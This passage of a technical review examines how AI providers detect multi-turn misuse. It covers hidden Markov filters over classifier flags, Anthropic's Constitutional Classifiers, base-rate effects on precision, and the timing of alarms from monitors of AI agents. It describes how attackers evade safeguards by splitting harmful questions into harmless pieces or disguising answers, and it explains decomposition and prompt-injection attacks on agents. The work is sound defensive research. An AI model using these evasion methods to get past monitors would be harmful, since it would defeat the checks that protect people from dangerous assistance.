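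The attacks come from CoSafe, the older dataset in which the number of turns perfectly separates gradual attacks from direct ones. The fixed-weight score had an AUC of 0.9999 on that dataset, but it was mostly measuring length, because most of the result came from drift, which is zero in a conversation with only one turn. When Mishra and colleagues compared the same three-turn attacks with 132 benign three-turn chats, the AUC fell to 0.083. The benign chats nearly always scored as more dangerous than the attacks because people moved freely between topics, while the attackers stayed on theirs.

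A flags-only detector can have the same problem. CUSUM's highest total and a running count of flags both tend to grow with the number of turns, so either would appear to perform well on a test with long attacks and short benign chats.

### Deployed classifiers that read context

Some companies' safeguards now judge messages in context. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways around these checks. Attackers could split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces, such as functions in a program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier that had not seen this instruction would see only an answer about food flavorings.

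The replacement, an exchange classifier, judges the reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing it. Professional testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. That is less than half the older rate per query, but it rests on only two cases. If the new classifier were as vulnerable as the older design, testers would still have found two or fewer about one time in five.

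Reading context with a full-sized classifier increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%. The final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, avoids most of this increase with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers Claude already computes while producing its reply. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run the model. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

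The probe also keeps a running score, an exponentially weighted average over the tokens of the reply. Averaging prevents one odd word from stopping an answer, and it requires storing only one number between tokens. A company could apply the same kind of average to flags across turns.

The 5.5% comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, while the 1% is Anthropic's figure for traffic to the older Claude Opus 4.0. Anthropic has since released several generations of models, whose safeguards may work differently. OpenAI's moderation tool still scores the text that a developer sends it, so "per-message classifier" remains accurate for many services. Where the classifier reads the whole conversation instead, a filter fitted to its flags has to allow for double counting.

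### Why keep only flags?

The usual reason for choosing a hidden Markov model over these detectors is that it needs less computation. A filter update takes a few multiplications, but the company has to run a classifier first to get the flags, and detectors that read context are no longer very slow. *DeepContext* takes 19 milliseconds per turn on a graphics processor and 474 on an ordinary processor. The filter's advantage is clearer in long conversations. Mishra and colleagues' signals took 73 milliseconds per turn to compute in an eight-turn conversation and 1,743 in a 128-turn conversation, because their program recomputed them from the beginning each time. The filter's computation per turn stays the same however long the conversation gets, as does a recurrent network's.

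A model with five parameters also needs less data than one with hundreds of millions, but only to estimate the parameters that describe ordinary users. The flag rate in the risky state still has to come from labelled misuse, and an error in that rate can turn evidence of misuse into evidence of innocence. The classifier that produces the flags has many more parameters, which also have to be trained.

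Anyone with the flags and the five parameters can recompute the probability and see which turns raised it, whereas a human reviewer can't interpret the 2,048 numbers in *DeepContext*'s state. But the flags don't show why the classifier flagged a message or whether it was right, so a reviewer handling a ban appeal must be able to read the conversation. Mishra and colleagues propose a compromise, a "decision certificate" that lists which signals contributed most and summarizes the relevant passages. It leaves out the thresholds so that users can't learn how to avoid them.

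Privacy may be the best argument for tracking flags instead of the text itself. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful stories that users build up picture by picture, recommends that providers keep all of a user's inputs in order and judge their combined meaning before each new request. During a conversation, this adds little to what the company already holds, since a chatbot needs the earlier messages to reply. After the conversation ends, however, the company could delete the text and keep only the flags.

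Even then, a record that someone's messages were often flagged for self-harm or sexual content is itself sensitive. Deleting the text also prevents the company from correcting old flags with an improved classifier, so an account's history will mix the outputs of several classifiers with different error rates.

### A filter across conversations

These strengths and weaknesses suggest using the two methods together. A context-reading classifier scores each conversation as a whole, and a hidden Markov filter combines those scores over an account's history, with each conversation as one step instead of each turn. The company stores one score per conversation, so it doesn't have to reread a year of text whenever the user returns.

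The filter's prediction step stays the same. In the correction step, the likelihood ratio of a score replaces that of a flag. Suppose labelled conversations give these invented figures:

| Classifier's score | Share of benign conversations | Share of misuse conversations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 95% | 30% | 0.32 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Above 0.7 | 1% | 40% | 40 |

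Suppose an account has four conversations in a row with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. If the account stays in one state and the scores are independent, the four conversations together multiply the odds of misuse by 7.5⁴, or about 3,200. If the probability of misuse was 1 in 10,000 beforehand, it rises to 24%, which could justify a human review. If the company had stored only a flag for scores above 0.7, the same conversations would be recorded as 0 0 0 0 and would divide the odds by about seven.

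The filter should use only one score per conversation, normally the last. If it used the score after every turn, it would count the early messages again each time the classifier reread them. The filter could instead use the highest score, in case users end with a few harmless questions. But longer conversations have more chances of a high score, so the company would need separate likelihood ratios for conversations of different lengths.

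The company also has to build the table from its own traffic. CRA-Net's misplaced threshold shows how far scores can shift between datasets, and the filter would repeat such an error in every conversation. The design can still mistake harmless conversations for misuse, since a novelist who writes four dark stories could have the same four scores.

None of the studies above tests this combination. CRA-Net comes closest because one of its eight inputs is an existing per-turn filter's score, but it works within a single conversation and learns its own way of combining the inputs.

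Reducing each conversation to one number also loses information. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticizes defences that read the whole conversation and then reduce it to a single score. It runs separate checks on the user's intent, the claims they make about themselves, the consistency of the dialogue and the final reply. A company could likewise store a separate score for each category of harm, which would help to tell a novelist from someone looking for a poison. These scores would still miss a user who spreads a task so thinly that every conversation looks innocent to a careful reader. To catch that user, the company would have to keep some of the content, such as a short summary of each conversation or the list of harmful components that Isak and Dressman propose.

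Alternatively, the filter could choose which accounts to examine more closely. The company might keep conversations for 30 days, run the filter on every account and have a language model read all the recent conversations of the highest-ranked 0.1%. With ten million accounts, that would be 10,000. The model could then connect requests from different sessions, which it couldn't do from scores alone. It would never see accounts the filter ranked low, so the company should also give it a random sample of other accounts to find out what the filter misses.

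## Testing a detector at realistic base rates

Researchers usually test misuse detectors on datasets where attacks are far more common than in real traffic. This need not distort recall or the false-alarm rate if the conversations are realistic, but it greatly inflates precision, the share of alarms that are correct. A company needs to know the precision to decide how to respond to an alarm.

### Precision when misuse is rare

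If π is the base rate, R the recall and A the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π·R / [π·R + (1 − π)·A].

Corll's phrase-matching score in *Peak + Accumulation* had a recall of 90.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1.20%. Attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations, so the precision was 81.5%. The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to a million conversations at several base rates.

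| Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 49,940 | 11,340 | 81.5% |
| 1% | 9,080 | 11,880 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 908 | 11,988 | 7.0% |
| 0.01% | 91 | 11,999 | 0.75% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector raises about 132 false alarms for every correct one. The total number of alarms is almost the same at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, so a company can't use it to judge how common misuse is.

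For half the alarms to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% at the same recall. Showing that a detector is this good takes many benign conversations. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign conversations, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Even no false alarms on Corll's 10,066 benign conversations would therefore show only that the rate was below 0.03%.

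WildChat is large enough for such a test. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), it contains 1,039,785 transcripts, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The transcripts are of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and people may use current models differently. Some contain real misuse, so people would have to read every conversation that set off an alarm to find out which alarms were false. *Invisible failures* left out conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit, which made sense for studying ordinary failures. A false-alarm test should keep them, because they include many of the harmless stories that set off false alarms.

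### Choosing a response from the costs of error

The rule for weighing the two errors on a single turn also works for other responses. Let F be the harm that a response does to an ordinary user, and L the harm it prevents when the user is a misuser. The company should act when the odds of misuse exceed F/L. Since these odds are π/(1 − π) before any flags, the likelihood ratio Λ of the evidence has to satisfy

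Λ > (F/L) · (1 − π)/π.

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the last factor is about 10,000. The next table gives the resulting thresholds for four responses, using invented values of F/L. The last column shows the average number of risky turns needed to reach each threshold at the running example's 0.556 nats of evidence per turn.

| Response | F/L | Minimum probability of misuse | Minimum likelihood ratio | Risky turns needed |
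|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra automated check | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10 | 4 |
| Human review | 0.02 | 2% | 200 | 10 |
| Refusing the next reply | 1 | 50% | 10,000 | 17 |
| Banning the account | 20 | 95% | 200,000 | 22 |

An alarm from Corll's score has a likelihood ratio of about 75 (0.908/0.012), which is enough to justify only the extra check. If people reviewed every alarm for ten minutes, it would take them about 2,000 hours per million conversations to find 91 cases of misuse. If innocent conversations that resemble misuse keep the probability of misuse below 0.5%, no number of flags can justify more than the extra check.

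F/L depends on the type of misuse. If missing a request for help with a biological weapon is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a biologist, the company should refuse even when the probability of misuse is only 0.1%. An alarm with a precision of 0.75% would then be enough to justify refusing.

The company needs only a rough estimate of the base rate. If misuse is ten times rarer than the company believes, the minimum likelihood ratio should be ten times higher, and reaching it takes slightly more than one additional flag in the running example.

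The company should apply the minimum probability to each case, not to the average alarm. If half of all alarms are correct but only a quarter of the borderline ones are, refusing at the borderline would be a mistake. Bans need particular care because ordinary users have many conversations. With a false-alarm rate of 1.20% per conversation and independent errors, someone who has 100 conversations a year has a 70% chance of at least one false alarm.

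An extra check can make the stronger responses reasonable. Suppose a second classifier confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones. Of the 12,090 alarms in the last row of the first table, it would pass on 82 correct and 120 false ones, raising precision to about 40%. This assumes the two classifiers make independent mistakes, but a story that misleads one may well mislead the other.

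*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system from the company Sword Health. A small classifier checks each message, in context, for a risk of self-harm or harm to others. A reasoning model then reviews what the classifier flagged, to rule out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events. If it confirms the risk, the system instructs the chatbot to give a safer reply, with suitable questions and crisis resources.

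On synthetic conversations, the system had a recall of 92% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Its precision was also 92%, because two thirds of the conversations were unsafe. If only one in a hundred were unsafe, precision would be about 6%. That might be acceptable when the system responds by asking about someone's safety, since an unnecessary question does much less harm than an unnecessary ban. Mishra and colleagues also suggest fairly mild responses to a high session score, such as a warning, added friction, an entry in an audit log or a stricter policy.

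### When the alarm comes

A correct alarm can still come too late to prevent harm, or so early that it interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, from the University of Oxford, measures the timing of alarms on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, models that act by calling software tools. It defines a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag comes between messages 25 and 68.

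The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, including existing safety classifiers and language models with various instructions. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of benign transcripts. The table gives results on decomposition attacks for four monitors based on Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
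| Agent's latest message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| User's tasks taken together, with the full history | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Agent's latest action, with the full history | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious passages that a first step extracts | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor with the highest AUC was the worst of the four at timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. The second monitor often made the minor mistake of flagging the user's request just before the agent acted on it. When the researchers accepted flags up to four messages before the window, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points, depending on the monitor.

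The benchmark also includes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. On these attacks, the monitor that judged the agent's latest action placed 95% of its first flags in the window, even though the median window was only two messages long, compared with ten for decomposition. The poor timing on decomposition therefore seems to occur mainly because suspicion builds up before the agent does anything harmful, and not just because the windows are narrow.

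An early flag is a mistake if the company responds by blocking the conversation, but it could be helpful if the company only starts watching more closely. Early flags earn no credit on the benchmark in either case.

A filter that uses only flags would more likely be late. The decomposed tasks had a median of seven requests. Seven turns flagged as risky, at 0.556 nats each, give a likelihood ratio of about 50, which is enough for an extra check but not for human review. Many decomposed tasks would draw fewer than seven flags.

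The 10% limit on false alarms is also far too high for a large service. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 1,000 alarms would be correct, even for a monitor with 96% recall. The researchers chose the thresholds for the timing results on the same benign transcripts they used for evaluation. When they used separate transcripts to choose the thresholds, the share of well-timed flags for the Gemma monitors fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

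Refusals also make false alarms harder to count. The researchers copied harmful transcripts and changed each copy so that the agent refused the first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm, but a company that wants to find malicious users might consider them correct.

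The timing of an alarm also depends on which turns provide evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studies how quickly a monitor can detect, at a fixed false-alarm rate, that a model has started making things up. It cites a finding that the first token of an invented passage is easier to detect than the later ones, with an AUC near 0.8 compared with 0.5. If misuse likewise drew flags mainly on the turn when it began, a hidden Markov filter would be a poor choice, because the later unflagged turns would lower its estimated probability of misuse.

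### Disagreement about the starting turn

To measure detection delay, researchers must know when misuse began, and people often disagree about this. Areias and colleagues had psychologists mark the turns on which a mental-health conversation showed a risk that called for action. In the 426 conversations where more than one psychologist found such a risk, they chose the same starting turn in 61.3%, were one turn apart in 13.4%, and were more than one turn apart in 25.4%.

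The company's system matched the psychologists' starting turn in 55.3% of unsafe conversations, which is not far below the rate at which the psychologists matched each other. The system was early in 1.9% of conversations and late in 34.8%. Part of this imbalance probably comes from the labels. A turn counted as risky if even one psychologist marked it, so the labeled starting turn was the earliest that any of them had chosen.

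The labelling rule also affects whether a conversation counts as dangerous. When the researchers required a majority of psychologists, rather than one, to judge a conversation dangerous, the system's precision for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%. Its results for self-harm hardly changed. Harm to others is closer to misuse than self-harm is, so misuse labels may be similarly sensitive to the rule.

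The Oxford benchmark has the same difficulty. Language models labelled the start of its decomposition windows, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose the same message 67.5% of the time. A difference between detectors of one or two turns in average delay could therefore come from the labels. Researchers can check this by measuring the delay from both the earliest and the latest turn that any annotator chose. If the same detector is faster either way, the result is more trustworthy.

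### Setting a threshold for repeated checks

A detector that checks after every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. The filter's probability carries over from turn to turn, so its high values come in runs. The company has to measure the share of benign conversations that set off the detector, because it can't calculate that share from the per-turn false alarm rate alone.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) solves this by counting false alarms per conversation. Its monitor uses a fixed threshold and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses it, so a benign conversation causes a false alarm exactly when its most suspicious score crosses the threshold. To calibrate a filter this way, a company would replay n benign conversations, record the highest filtered probability in each, and choose the threshold from those values.

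One way to choose it, conformal risk control, takes the lowest threshold at which the number of false alarms, k, satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate the company will accept. With 10,000 benign conversations and an ε of 0.1%, at most nine may set off an alarm. The false-alarm rate on new conversations will then be at most 0.1% on average over all the samples the company could have drawn.

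A company with an unlucky sample could still exceed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It can instead compute an upper confidence limit for the false-alarm rate and keep that limit below ε. With 95% confidence and an exact binomial limit, at most four of the 10,000 conversations can set off an alarm. This protects ordinary users better, but the stricter threshold lowers recall.

Both methods need large samples when the target rate is very low. For an ε of 0.001%, conformal risk control requires at least 99,999 benign conversations, even if none of them sets off an alarm. Both methods also assume that future benign conversations resemble the sample. The rate is an average over conversations of all lengths, so long conversations can have many more false alarms than short ones. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their single threshold does not adjust for how scores change over time, and suggest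 a separate threshold for each step as future work.

The evaluation used conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. After every turn, Llama Guard scored the conversation so far, and the method used that score. The false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limits, but recall remained below 80%. A more complex sequential test caught more attacks, while the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier. However, delay here means the share of the conversation that had passed before a correct alarm, which leaves out missed attacks. A detector that catches only blatant early attacks would therefore look fast.

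Zhang and colleagues instead calibrate for missed attacks, setting the threshold to stop a chosen share of attacks in time. The guarantee held in most of their tests on attack strategies missing from the calibration data. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their best detector let through 20% of attacks that used prompts written by human red-teamers, and 47% when they instructed the target model to be more compliant. A company can't set both error rates with a single threshold, so when misuse is rare, the company will usually have to set the false-alarm rate and accept the resulting recall.

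A detector whose score takes few values may have no threshold that gives close to the desired false-alarm rate. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which studies warnings about failing AI agents, reports an extreme case in which about 12% of successful runs reached a monitor's highest risk level. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, that monitor could never raise an alarm.

Counting flags has a milder version of this problem. Over eight turns with the loose classifier, raising the alarm at three flags gives a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, and raising it at four gives 0.04%. To compare the count with another detector at exactly 0.1%, researchers can raise the alarm at four flags, and also at three in a random 12% of cases. Recall is then 44%, compared with 41% when they always wait for four. Without this adjustment, the filter could seem better than the count just because its probabilities take more values.

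### The missing experiment

About a dozen literature searches found no study that fits a hidden Markov model to per-turn misuse flags from conversations with a language model. The closest work uses different observations or hidden states.

In *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, Picano and Niyato (2026) use Bayesian filtering to track which of five hidden stages a user's relationship with a chatbot is in, from using it as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. The observations are cues in the user's messages, and the chatbot's replies affect the transitions between stages. This is very similar to an input-output hidden Markov model for misuse, but the harm is emotional dependence. They tested their method for choosing replies in simulation.

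*Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) fits hidden Markov models to emotion scores for each utterance in 57 medical consultations. The states it finds last for several utterances, so turn-by-turn scores can contain the kind of persistence a filter relies on. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) treats malicious intent as a hidden state, but has a language model keep a written summary of the evidence instead of calculating a probability.

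In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) propose a hidden Markov model with six attack stages for sequences of an agent's tool calls. They have not yet built it or estimated its transition probabilities. They found no benchmark with suitable labelled sessions, so they traced five known attacks through the model by hand.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested a Markov model on agents, but its states are visible. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, its most powerful tool and whether its actions can be undone. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%.

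The type of task may explain most of this success. The monitor used separate transition probabilities for four types of task. Violations occurred in 100% of the communication runs and 80% of the data-handling runs, but in only 3% to 4% of the others. Flagging every communication and data-handling task would catch 97% of violations across all 357 runs, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. A test of the hidden Markov filter should therefore match misuse and benign conversations by topic as well as length.

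Zhang and colleagues found no existing dataset with all the labels they needed, so a proper test would probably need new data too. The misuse conversations should include confirmed real cases found by means other than flags. The benign ones should include fiction, medicine and security work. At least two people should mark where misuse begins and whether the user got harmful help, so that failed attempts can be counted separately. The conversations should vary in length, since a filter adds little to a count if they are all short.

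The researchers would run one per-message classifier on every conversation, save its scores and turn them into flags at several thresholds, such as a strict one, a loose one and one in between. They would then compare:

- the hidden Markov filter, with and without return to the ordinary state
- a count of all flags, and a count over the last eight turns
- CUSUM
- a classifier that reads the full transcript

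The first three detectors should receive the same flags. The researchers would fit each detector on one set of conversations, calibrate it on a second and test it on a third, with each account in only one set. They would set the thresholds so that all the detectors have the same false-alarm rate, for example 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. At 0.01%, 100,000 benign test conversations would produce only about ten false alarms, so that rate would remain uncertain. A thousand misuse conversations would be enough to compare recall. If two detectors disagreed on 10% of them, the difference in recall would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

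The researchers could also shuffle the flags within each conversation and run the filter again with a recalibrated threshold. This keeps the number of flags the same but changes their order. If recall doesn't fall, the filter isn't benefiting from the order, and a method that only counts flags would probably work as well.

The test should also include attackers who know how the detector works and can see its probability after each turn. They should have to complete a harmful task, and evaluators should check the result, because someone who avoids the alarm by asking only harmless questions hasn't defeated the detector. The researchers would report how many tasks the attackers completed before an alarm and how many turns each took. They should then refit the detectors on these attempts and let the attackers try again, since a company would also update its detector.

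To measure detection delay, the researchers should report the share of all misuse conversations caught before the misuse began, on the turn it began, and within one, two, five and ten turns afterwards. The total would include missed conversations, so a detector couldn't appear fast by catching only the easy cases.
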